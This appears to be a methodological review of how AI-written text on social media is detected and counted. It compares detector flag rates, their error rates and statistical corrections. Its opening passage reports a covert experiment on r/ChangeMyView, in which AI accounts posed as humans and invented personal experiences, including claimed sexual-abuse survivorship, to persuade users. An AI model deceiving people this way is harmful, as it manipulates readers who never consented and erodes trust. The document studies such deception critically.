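Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The median comment has 226 words, which is long enough for commercial detectors but far longer than a typical post.

The archive doesn't record which model wrote each comment, or which comments came from the version trained on the community's own successful replies. A researcher could measure what share a detector catches overall, but not whether it does worse on that version, as the results for tweets from adapted models suggest it would. Reports of the experiment's size also differ. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, the researchers' abstract mentions 1,061 posts that received a comment, and the archive covers 1,515 threads.

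Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments' rhetoric. About 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person, 75% cited outside sources such as laws or studies, and 65% claimed personal experience, which a language model can't have had. In one, the writer claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Invented experience could help such comments pass as human, because readers in a study by Jakesch and colleagues treated first-person writing as a sign of a human author.

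Jaidka and Ahmed contrast these figures with earlier studies of the same community, in which most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. They suggest that the difference is characteristic of the covert accounts. Other AI comments may not show it, because the experiment's system chose replies in a tournament meant to find the most persuasive one. Someone using a chatbot to tidy up a comment would not produce the same pattern. The comparison also relies on other researchers' samples, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that the comments still need to be compared with human replies in the same threads.

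Researchers are unlikely to get more material from experiments like this one. The University of Zurich formally warned the project's lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. The university's ethics committee said it would consult online communities before similar experiments in future, and r/ChangeMyView's moderators said they would have refused permission.

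## Platform-wide counts of flagged posts

Accounts of known origin are too rare to show how much of a platform's text AI writes. Researchers and detection companies estimate this by running a detector over a very large collection of posts and reporting the share it flags. Published figures range from about 2% of Reddit comments to 42% of LinkedIn posts. Much of that gap probably reflects real differences in AI use, but the counts also differ in whose posts they cover, their minimum post length, and how they treat text that AI only edited.

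### Four counts side by side

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments. They trained a social media detector, OSM-Det, on human posts from 2018 to 2021 and on AI text from 12 models, some of which had only polished a real post. *CrisisFake* later tested OSM-Det. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied only Reddit, using Fast-DetectGPT.

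The other two counts come from Pangram and GPTZero, companies that sell detectors. Each offers a browser extension that labels posts as the user scrolls. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports what Pangram's extension found, and *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports what GPTZero's found.

| | Sun and colleagues | La Cava and colleagues | Spero (Pangram) | Cui (GPTZero) |
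|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of posts | 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit | 38.1 million comments from 51 large Reddit communities | 1,002,627 posts from extension users' feeds | 43 million posts from extension users' feeds |
| Period | January 2022 to October 2024 (Reddit to July 2024) | January 2022 to December 2024 | April to June 2026 | February to October 2026 |
| Length floor | 150 characters | 250 tokens, which kept 9.0 million comments | 50 words | Not stated in its summary |
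| Detector | OSM-Det | Fast-DetectGPT | Pangram 3.3 | GPTZero |
| Threshold | Detector's own label | Score of at least 0.99 | Detector's own label | Detector's own label |
| Categories | Human, AI (including AI-polished) | Human, AI | Human, mixed, AI | Human, mixed, AI |
| Flag rate | Reddit 1.31% to 2.45%; Medium 1.77% to 37.03%; Quora 2.06% to a peak of 38.95% | Monthly peaks of up to 8.46% in a single community | 13.8% overall | July to October: 18% across five platforms; LinkedIn 42%, Facebook 25%, X 13%, Reddit and YouTube about 5% |
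| Correction for errors | None | None | None | None |

High counts help advertise both companies' products. GPTZero's website has a countdown to an entirely AI-written feed, extrapolated from growth rates on X, LinkedIn and Reddit. But GPTZero's own flag rate has stayed between 18% and 19% since July, according to *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026). Commercial interest can't fully explain high counts, though, because Sun and colleagues don't sell a detector and found rates above 30% on Medium and Quora.

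### Counts that are close to the error rate

Sun and colleagues tested OSM-Det on 53,321 human-written Reddit texts, and it wrongly flagged 1.70% of them. From January to November 2022, before most people had access to a capable chatbot, it flagged about 1.3% of new Reddit comments, so nearly all of those flags were probably false positives. In July 2024 it flagged 2.45%. A little over half of those flagged comments were human-written if the false-positive rate was still 1.3%, and more than two-thirds were if it was 1.70%.

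The rise on Reddit may still be real, since it began just after ChatGPT's release. But people wrote most of the flagged comments, so those comments are a poor sample for studying how AI writes on Reddit.

Medium's flag rate was also near the error rate in 2022, at about 1.8%, but it then climbed to 37.03%. Errors at the 2022 rate would account for only about 3% of those flags. Quora's rate peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and had fallen to about 20% by autumn 2024, although the paper's abstract presents the peak as the end of a rise. Sun and colleagues also tracked words that are especially common in AI text, such as "crucial" and "essential". Their use rose on Medium and Quora but not on Reddit. This check doesn't require labelling individual posts, but people can pick up such words from AI without using it to write their posts.

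La Cava and colleagues tried to avoid false positives by setting a strict threshold of 0.99. Lowering it to 0.95 doubled their estimate. The score is the software's estimate of the probability that AI wrote the text, which depends on how common AI-written text is assumed to be. If half of all texts are assumed to be AI-written, a score of 0.99 means that AI is 99 times as likely as a person to produce that wording. In a community where 1% of comments are AI-written, a comment with exactly that score is as likely to be human as AI.

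The highest monthly share of flagged comments that La Cava and colleagues found was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, which their abstract rounds to 9%. The detector had been flagging comments there since before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues read these early comments, found missing punctuation and repetitive patterns, and concluded that older text generators had probably written them. Teenagers repeating or pasting a phrase seem at least as likely an explanation, because repeated wording is easy for a language model to predict. For submissions, the posts that start a thread, the highest peak was 7.53%, in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for about a month. The other comment peaks, such as 6.33% in r/askscience in July 2023, are more plausible as signs of AI use.

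### Who supplied the posts

The academic collections include comments that hardly anyone read, while the extensions record only posts that reached somebody's feed. According to PPC Land, Pangram did this deliberately, to see what people encounter rather than to model a platform-wide rate. Spero told 404 Media that nobody had really studied "how much AI content people are actually seeing". Pangram counts each post once, however many of its users saw it, so 13.8% is a share of distinct posts, not views. If AI posts get less reach than human ones, readers see less AI text than the figure suggests.

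Extension users are also an unusual group, since they installed software to spot AI writing. They may follow more technology accounts than most people, which could raise the count, because Sun and colleagues found that technology and software development had the highest flag rates on Medium. They may also unfollow accounts that the extension keeps flagging, which would lower the count. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector* is an extension for an invitation-only study of X and LinkedIn feeds. Invitations should reduce self-selection, but the study uses Pangram to detect AI writing, so it would share Pangram's errors.

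Counts of flagged posts also depend on what platforms remove. LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune (2026). Readers never see those comments, so no extension can count them. A stricter filter could therefore lower the flag rate even if people and programs wrote as much AI text as before.

An overall rate also depends on how users divide their time between platforms. With GPTZero's rate for each platform held fixed, a group whose scanned posts are 10% from LinkedIn, 40% from X and 50% from Reddit would have an overall flag rate of 12%. A group with 30% from LinkedIn, 20% each from Facebook and X, and 15% each from Reddit and YouTube would have a rate of 22%.

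This makes GPTZero's most dramatic trend hard to interpret. Hutchinson reports a rise from 10% early in the year to 19% by July, but the first figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and the second adds Facebook and YouTube. The LinkedIn trend is better evidence because it covers a single platform. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports about 30% in March and 42% in July, from more than 10 million posts. Even so, the mix of people using the new extension probably changed between March and July.

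### Length, replies and mixed text

Minimum-length floors exclude many posts. La Cava and colleagues could score only 24% of the comments they collected. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) dropped 29% of their LinkedIn posts because they had fewer than 50 words. If a floor excludes 29% of posts and a detector flags 30% of the rest, the rate for all posts could be as low as 21%, if AI wrote none of the short ones. It would be 30% if AI wrote short and long posts equally often.

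AI posts do seem to be longer. GPTZero flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice its overall rate. Pangram's rates by length, as The Decoder reports them, show the same pattern on the three platforms that both companies' headline figures cover:

| Platform | Pangram, 50 to 250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, all scanned posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
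| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |

Detectors miss more AI text when posts are short, but that can't explain most of the gap in flagged rates between short and long posts on X. If AI were equally common in both, Pangram would have to be missing more than two-thirds of the short AI-written posts. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, it missed 1.7% of AI passages under 50 words. Posts from models adapted to a platform could go undetected at any length, so the comparison mainly concerns text from ordinary chatbots.

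Including replies lowers the platform-wide rates. In Pangram's Reddit sample, the detector labeled 98.1% of replies as human-written and flagged 11.6% of top-level posts as AI. Replies made up 72% of the sample, so the combined rate was only 4.4%. With equal numbers of posts and replies, it would have been nearly 7%. Length explains part of the difference, but Spero reports that a top-level post was still 5.25 times as likely as a reply to be AI-generated when length was held constant.

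LinkedIn's comments seem to have a similar effect. LinkedIn supplied a third of all the items Pangram scanned and 62% of those it flagged as AI, which works out to a flag rate of about 26% for LinkedIn. That is below the rate for either length group in the table, so the table presumably leaves out comments.

The treatment of mixed text can change a headline figure even more. Pangram classed 23.9% of X's long-form articles as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed, so including mixed articles roughly doubles the rate, to 47%. Including mixed posts would raise GPTZero's overall rate only from 18% to 21%. GPTZero's categories have also changed. *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms* lists "AI Polished" as a fourth label, but the December count has three, so polished posts must now fall under one of the others.

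### Which comparisons hold

| Comparison | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medium in early 2022 and in October 2024, Sun and colleagues | Yes | Same detector and floor, and the rise is about twenty times the error rate |
| LinkedIn and Reddit in 2026, within either company's count | Mostly | Same detector and type of user, but a different mix of lengths and replies |
| Reddit comments in 2024 (2.45%, OSM-Det) and Reddit replies in 2026 (1.9% AI or mixed, Pangram) | No | The detectors' errors are as large as the difference |
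| Medium in 2024 (37%, OSM-Det) and in 2026 (28% to 31%, Pangram) | No | OSM-Det learned to treat polished text as AI, and Pangram's figure leaves out mixed text |
| LinkedIn at 41% (Pangram) and at 42% (GPTZero) | No | Pangram's figure covers only posts over 250 words |

So the apparent fall in AI writing on Medium may come entirely from differing definitions, and the close match on LinkedIn is partly a coincidence. The order of the platforms is more reliable, because Pangram and GPTZero both find far more AI text on LinkedIn than on X, and more on X than on Reddit. Formal business prose might produce extra false positives on LinkedIn, but they would have to be very common to account for a gap of more than 25 points.

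Wu and colleagues ran EditLens, Pangram's open detector of AI editing, on LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, and it put 6.56% of them in its highest class, "AI-generated". This gives a rough idea of how common false positives are. Pangram's commercial detector makes fewer errors in most tests than EditLens did here, but nobody has published its flag rate on these posts, which would be a better guide to its false positive rate on LinkedIn than any benchmark.

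### AI scores and engagement on LinkedIn

Counting flagged posts across a platform requires only an average, but researchers also use detectors' scores to study the effects of AI writing. Wu and colleagues studied whether LinkedIn posts get more reactions and comments when AI helped write them. They scored 995,629 public posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, which gives each post a probability of belonging to each of four classes, from human-written to AI-generated. They combined these probabilities into one score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.504 across the posts.

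The main analysis compares posts by the same author, so that famous people don't distort the result. It uses 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. The median post had 76, so 1.5% is about one extra reaction or comment. Wu and colleagues conclude that authors have an incentive to use AI.

They then tested whether ten features of the posts could account for the association. Together, the features accounted for 92.4% of it. Post length alone accounted for 59.9%, because longer posts scored higher and got more engagement. Links accounted for 34.0%, because posts with links scored lower and got less engagement. Closing questions and requests to comment, share or follow each contributed a little. Once the model included all ten features, the score had no detectable association with engagement,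 although a small one with comments remained.

If EditLens measures AI use correctly, AI helps because people who use it write longer posts with fewer links, and such posts get more engagement. But EditLens might instead give higher scores to longer posts and lower scores to posts with links, whoever wrote them. The same association between scores and engagement would then appear even if nobody on LinkedIn used AI, because longer posts get more engagement.

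### Does the detector's error vary with length?

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether EditLens's errors vary with length above their 50-word floor.

A small bias in the detector could explain the association between score and length. Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 3% greater length. Combined with the overall spread of scores and post lengths, this roughly implies that a post twice as long scored only about 0.01 higher. By the same reasoning, posts with a link scored about 0.03 lower than posts without one. EditLens gave the old LinkedIn posts an average score of 0.390, although practically all of them were human-written and should have scored near 0. With an average error that large, the detector could easily be off by another 0.01 when a post doubles in length.

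There is some reason to expect such a bias. A web address looks nothing like chatbot prose, so it might lower a post's score directly. Deleting the address and scoring the post again would test this. The effect of length can be tested on the old posts, without new data. If longer posts from 2012 to 2022 also score higher than shorter ones by the same author, AI can't be the reason. Running the whole engagement analysis on those posts would show how much of the 1.5% appears without any AI.

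If EditLens's errors were instead unrelated to a post's length or links, they would make a real association look weaker than it is, so 1.5% could also be an underestimate.

Other choices changed the result more than errors of this size would. Without adjustments, Wu and colleagues found that posts with higher scores had slightly less engagement, but after they accounted for the author's followers and the date, those posts had slightly more. The way they collected posts may also have affected the result. They started with a random sample, then added posts that the sampled authors had recently published, commented on or reacted to. A post added because someone reacted to it had engagement by definition, and only 1.2% of the posts had none.

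Earlier studies with other detectors also found conflicting results on engagement. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles averaged 69 "claps" (the site's likes), against 128 for the rest, and the gap persisted among authors with similar numbers of followers. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues compared flagged and unflagged comments in 102 combinations of community and month. In 76 there was no consistent difference, and in 25 of the other 26 the flagged comments scored higher. Flagged comments were longer in every type of community, and La Cava and colleagues didn't match comments by length.

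### What the older posts show about a single post

To validate the scores, Wu and colleagues compared the recent posts with 109,355 posts from October 2012 to March 2022. The recent posts averaged 0.504 and the older posts averaged 0.390, a difference with a Cohen's d of 0.91. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

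The scores of individual posts can overlap a lot even when d between the groups is large. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about 18% of the old posts would score higher than the average recent one, and a randomly chosen recent post would outscore a randomly chosen old one 74% of the time. With a threshold that flags 1% of the old posts, EditLens would flag about 8% of the recent ones.

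These figures describe how well the score separates recent posts from old ones, and many recent posts are human-written. EditLens may separate AI text from human text better than this, but the comparison can't show by how much, because nobody knows which recent posts AI wrote. Something besides AI could also have raised the recent posts' scores. The two sets came from different data providers, and 53% of the older posts reached 50 words, compared with 71% of the recent ones, so the posts probably differ in length and style.

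The class labels give a plainer picture of the errors:

| EditLens class | Posts from 2012 to 2022 | Posts from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written (lowest) | 41.9% | 15.3% |
| The two classes in between | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| AI-generated (highest) | 6.56% | 23.16% |

More than half of the old posts fell into the two middle classes, as if AI had edited them. Counting every post above the lowest class as AI-assisted would therefore give a false-positive rate of 58%. The highest class is more informative, but if its false-positive rate is still 6.56%, up to 28% of the recent posts in it could be false positives.

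The recent scores also lie close together, with half of them between 0.414 and 0.594. This matters for the study's analysis of change over time, in which Wu and colleagues split each author's posts into an earlier and a later half and describe authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 as having increased their AI use. The average score of these 6,616 authors rose from 0.412 to 0.579, while that of another 6,314 authors fell from 0.580 to 0.414. If people were steadily taking up AI, many more authors' scores should have risen than fallen. Chance variation would produce two groups this similar in size and in how much their scores changed, since the median author had only seven posts to average over. Some of these authors surely did change their habits, but the scores can't be used to identify them.

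The study's comparison of countries has a similar problem with language. Authors in Brazil had the highest average score, 0.589, compared with 0.492 in the United States, and the researchers interpret the higher scores outside the US and UK as heavier AI use. But only 5.7% of the Brazilian authors' posts were in English, and those averaged 0.483, slightly below the American figure, though they came from just 118 authors. Brazilians may use AI more when they write in Portuguese, or EditLens may give Portuguese text higher scores whoever wrote it. Scoring Portuguese posts from before AI writing tools were common would help separate the two explanations.

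## Validating and correcting labels before using them in research

None of the platform-wide counts corrects for its detector's errors. In the LinkedIn engagement study by Wu and colleagues, a small detector bias linked to post length could explain the main result. Researchers can deal with both problems if they know how often their detector errs on the kind of posts they are studying. Published benchmarks rarely provide that error rate because they use other texts, so researchers have to measure it themselves and make several choices before they see any results.

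### Defining the label

A study of whether people let chatbots write their posts should count only AI-generated text, while a study of how AI changes the style of a platform should probably count edited text too. Researchers also need to decide how much of each document to label, because the label for one part can differ from the label for the whole. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran Pangram on the titles and abstracts of computer science preprints on arXiv, then on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged. It flagged only 249 of the full texts (58%).

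Among review articles from 2025, 43% were classified as AI-written when judged by their abstracts and 26% when judged by their full texts. The first figure describes how many authors used AI for the abstract, and the second how many used it for most of the paper. Researchers studying social media similarly have to choose whether to classify posts, threads or whole accounts. Before running the detector, they also have to decide the minimum share of AI wording that counts and how to handle "mixed" verdicts.

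### Human controls and the 3/n rule

To measure the false-positive rate, researchers need human-written posts that match the posts they will label in platform, language and length. Posts from before 2022 are the easiest to get. Old posts may not resemble new ones, so a smaller set of recent posts that people wrote under observation is a useful check.

A detector that flags none of these posts still has an unknown false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent posts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

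(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. A clean result on 300 posts therefore rules out only rates above 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000.

The rule applies separately to every group that a study compares. Pangram flagged none of the computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 that Elazar and Antoniak tested. If that sample was as large as their later one, 3,600 papers, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 0.08%. But only about 325 of the later papers were review articles, the type in dispute, and for a group of that size the limit is about 0.9%.

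The rule also assumes that the posts are independent. Three hundred posts by ten people provide much less evidence than 300 posts by 300 people, so it's best to take one post per author. If the detector does make mistakes, estimating an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 posts.

### AI controls from several current models

A detector's sensitivity depends on which model wrote the text and what the user asked for. A useful set of AI controls therefore includes posts from several current models, written in response to requests people plausibly make, such as tidying up a draft, writing a post from an idea, or writing one that sounds casual. If the study concerns influence campaigns, the set should also include posts from models adapted to the platform.

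Testing a detector on only one collection of AI texts can give a very misleading estimate of how much AI text it catches. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an October 2026 study of web pages, the open Pangram detector released with EditLens caught between 66% and 100% of English AI text, depending on the collection, and Binoculars caught between 36% and 73%. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting an average, because nobody knows which collection is most like the texts people publish.

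Researchers also have to exclude any texts the detector was trained on when validating it. The open Pangram detector was trained on part of the EditLens collection. Its measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text was 90% with that collection included and 73% without it. Using the higher figure would have made the study's estimate of the amount of AI text about a fifth too low.

Languages other than English need their own AI controls. The open Pangram detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts, which came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages in the study were in languages that none of its test collections covered.

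### Fixing the threshold and the prompt

Researchers should choose the threshold on one part of the controls and measure the error rates on another. If a language model is the judge, they should also use the first part to choose the model version, the exact prompt and the rule that turns replies into labels. If researchers make these choices after seeing the results, they can easily end up choosing whatever supports their hypothesis.

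Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as identifying a text's stance or political ideology, using 18 language models and several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. By choosing a suitable model and prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

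Even when researchers acted honestly, a reasonable choice of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. Many of these hypotheses had results near the usual significance cut-off, where small differences between labels can change the conclusion. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% may be too high for current ones. But the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion that Baumann and colleagues could account for, so a better prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

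### Reporting both error rates

Comparing a detector's flag rate with the known share of AI texts in a test set is a weak check because false positives and misses can cancel out. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found this happening with hate speech labels. Zephyr, a small open model, labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hateful, the same share as human annotators did. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, about 68 mistakes in each direction.

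These errors would not cancel out in a collection with a different share of hateful tweets. If only 10% were hateful, Zephyr would flag 6.8% of all tweets correctly and 21.5% wrongly, for a total of 28%. A researcher tracking a fall from 43% to 10% would measure less than half of the drop. The same would happen with AI labels if AI use changed during the study period, so a study has to report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately, each with its interval.

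### Correcting a flag rate

With both error rates, researchers can estimate the true share of AI posts from the share that the detector flags. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let q be the flag rate, p the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Flags come from the AI posts that the detector catches and the human posts that it wrongly flags:

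q = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + p × (s − f)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

GPTZero's extension, for example, flagged 18% of posts across five platforms. Nobody has published GPTZero's error rates on those posts, so the table shows the corrected prevalence under several assumed rates.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 85% | Sensitivity 95% |
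|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| 2% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a detector flags 18% of posts as AI-written, the true share could be nearly a third or zero, depending on the detector's error rates. At 85% sensitivity, raising the false-positive rate from 2% to 10% lowers the estimate from 19.3% to 10.7%.

When a detector's flag rate equals its false-positive rate, the corrected prevalence is zero, whatever the detector's sensitivity. Binoculars came very close to this on r/Democrats, where its 2024 flag rate was almost equal to its 2019 rate, which serves as the false-positive rate. With a sensitivity of 85%, the true AI share in 2024 could still be up to about 6%, given the margin of error on those two rates.

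A flag rate below the false-positive rate gives an impossible negative estimate of prevalence. This means either that chance produced the difference or that the human controls don't resemble the posts. Researchers should report such a result instead of rounding it up to zero. If sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the detector flags human and AI posts equally often, so its labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

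The controls also limit how precise the estimate can be. If researchers label N posts and measure the error rates on h human and a AI controls, the standard error of p is approximately

√[ q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/h + p² × s(1 − s)/a ] / (s − f)

With millions of posts, the first term almost disappears, but the other two stay the same. If the error rates come from 300 human and 300 AI controls, the estimate is 19.3% ± 1.8 points at a 2% false-positive rate and 10.7% ± 4.1 points at a 10% rate. Labelling more posts would barely narrow either interval.

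### One correction for each group

Elazar and Antoniak show that comparing groups requires a separate correction for each. Besides Pangram, they used Alpha, which estimates the AI share of a whole group of texts from how often certain adjectives appear, without labelling individual texts. For papers from 2020 to 2022, Alpha's estimates were 13.1% for review articles and 1.9% for other papers. Nearly all of this must be error, so they used each group's rate to correct its later estimates.

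For 2025, the corrected share was 28.2% for review articles and 18.9% for other papers. If Alpha missed no AI text, the uncorrected shares would have been about 38% and 20%. Correcting each group with its own false-positive rate therefore cut the gap between them from about 17 points to 9. Using one average rate for both would have left it at nearly 18.

Pangram's uncorrected estimate of the gap was 20 points, so both methods show more AI writing in review articles but differ on how much more. Elazar and Antoniak's correction also assumes that Alpha's false-positive rates stayed the same after 2022. If the style of human-written review articles changed in those years, the corrected figures would be off by an unknown amount.

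### A correction across 5.1 million web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* is the fullest application to date. Its researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly collects pages from across the web. The snapshots date from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers used the 30 from before 2022 as human controls, so the controls came from the same source as the pages they wanted to measure and were collected the same way.

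They set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts. On real pages from before 2022, the rates were higher and varied a lot:

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram detector | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
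| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The open Pangram detector made the most mistakes on the longest English pages, although longer texts should be easier to classify. Its false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates as well as prose affected its results. A researcher relying on the benchmark would have expected a 1% error rate everywhere.

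The paper also reports false-positive rates of 9.0% to 12.9% for the open Pangram detector on "English pages", depending on how central a site is in the web's network of links. These rates are higher than the 4.5% probably because they include pages that contain both English and another language, which the English version of the detector also scored. Weighting the rates for English-only and mixed-language pages by the number of pages in each group gives 10.4%, which is within the reported range and reproduces the paper's estimate that both detectors would flag about 5,400 pages by chance. So the 4.5% rate applies only to English-only pages, and the rate for all pages the English version scored is about 10%.

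The researchers checked that these flags were errors by running the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

#### Two detectors with separate errors

A second detector adds information only if it makes different mistakes. On 1.77 million old pages containing English, the open Pangram detector and Binoculars had 5,278 flagged pages in common, very close to the number expected if their errors were unrelated. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of the main estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as the open detector. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the benchmark texts that the open detector missed, but only 4% of those the open detector caught.

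The researchers estimated from their model that Binoculars was close to useless on real pages, with a sensitivity of about 5% in the early period, far below its benchmark results. The final estimate therefore depends mostly on one other detector.

#### The 24% estimate and its limits

The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated prevalence and error rates together, instead of applying one Rogan–Gladen correction. They allowed false-positive rates to differ by language, length, site type and position in the link network, then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in each snapshot. For August 2026, they estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

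That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, which mostly comes from assumptions about how the detectors' errors changed after 2021. The main model lets the error rates shift once, after the control period. Other versions that allow this shift gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. A rising flag rate can mean more AI text or more false positives, and the pilot data couldn't separate the two. Running Pangram 4 on a random sample of recent pages would help, because it made almost no mistakes on the old ones.

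Two other figures in the paper suggest that the correction is imperfect:

- **Some false positives remain.** The model estimated that AI text was already on 0.8% to 4.9% of pages in 2019, depending on how central the site was. Hardly any such text existed then. For December 2021 the overall estimate was about 2%, so the increase of 21.7 points since then is safer than the level of 23.6%.
- **The assumed sensitivity is high.** The published statistics imply that the model put the open Pangram detector's sensitivity on recent English pages at roughly 93% or more. On RAID, a large benchmark, it was 72%. If that lower figure were right for real pages, about 43% of English-only pages would contain AI text instead of 33%. RAID mostly contains text from models of around 2023, so it may be a poor guide to recent pages.

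These results don't give a figure for social media, because the study covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text and Common Crawl can't reach much of what people post on the major platforms. A platform with an archive of old posts could use the same method, but it would have to measure how the detector's sensitivity varies with post length. The study could not do this, so its estimate that long pages were twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text assumes that the detector caught the same share of AI text at every length.

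### Why average accuracy does not protect a regression

Correcting a total is simpler than studying how AI use relates to other things. Researchers typically study those relationships with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. Detector errors that are unrelated to the outcome usually just make a real association look weaker, but errors that vary with the outcome can create an association that doesn't exist.

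Suppose AI wrote 10% of both the popular and the unpopular posts in a sample of 10,000. A detector correctly flags 85% of the AI-written posts in each group, but it wrongly flags 1% of the unpopular human posts and 7% of the popular ones, perhaps because popular posts are longer.

| | 5,000 unpopular posts | 5,000 popular posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Flag rate | 9.4% | 14.8% | 5.4 points |
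| Corrected with the average false-positive rate (4%) | 6.7% | 13.3% | 6.7 points |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The detector labels 94.9% of the posts correctly, but 61% of the posts it flags are popular, which falsely suggests that AI helps people get attention. Correcting with the detector's average error rates makes this false difference between popular and unpopular posts larger. Removing it requires correcting each group with its own error rates, measured on separate samples of popular and unpopular posts known to be human-written.

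Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found the same problem in real data, though with labels for toxic comments instead of AI authorship. They used 1.25 million news comments, each rated by several people. In the human ratings, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each additional level of replies. In labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, it rose by 0.93 points per level.

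The word "you" was the main cause of the false rise in toxicity with thread depth. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't use "you" or related words, and 51% of those that used them four or more times. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's false positives increased with depth. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared.

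The usual correction raised Haiku's slope from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, even further from the human result. It divides a slope by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a difference of about 0.46 for Haiku. This undoes the weakening that random errors cause, but it also magnifies any trend the errors created. In simulations with 2,000 human labels each, Yue and Vance applied the correction to 471 combinations of a labelling method, a collection of texts and a statistic. In 89% of these, the corrected 95% interval contained the human result less than 90% of the time.

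High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out this kind of bias either. Yue and Vance calculated that a model could have a kappa of 0.9 with those labels, flag the right number of comments, and still produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

### Testing the analysis on old posts

Running the whole analysis on texts known to be negative is a useful test because it shows bias in the labels directly. Among comments that people had rated non-toxic, Haiku's flags still rose by 1.02 points per level of replies, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater.

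Researchers can run the same test on AI labels using posts from before language models, as Wu and colleagues could with their older LinkedIn posts. The test can show whether false positives vary with the outcome, but not whether the detector misses more AI text in popular posts than in unpopular ones.

### Design-based supervised learning

A more general repair uses reference labels for a random sample of the posts being studied. Egami and colleagues' version is called design-based supervised learning. The researcher decides the chance π that each post has of entering the sample, then gets a reference label for each sampled post. Posts outside the sample keep the detector's label, coded as 1 for AI and 0 for human. Each sampled post gets a corrected value:

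corrected value = detector label + (reference label − detector label) / π

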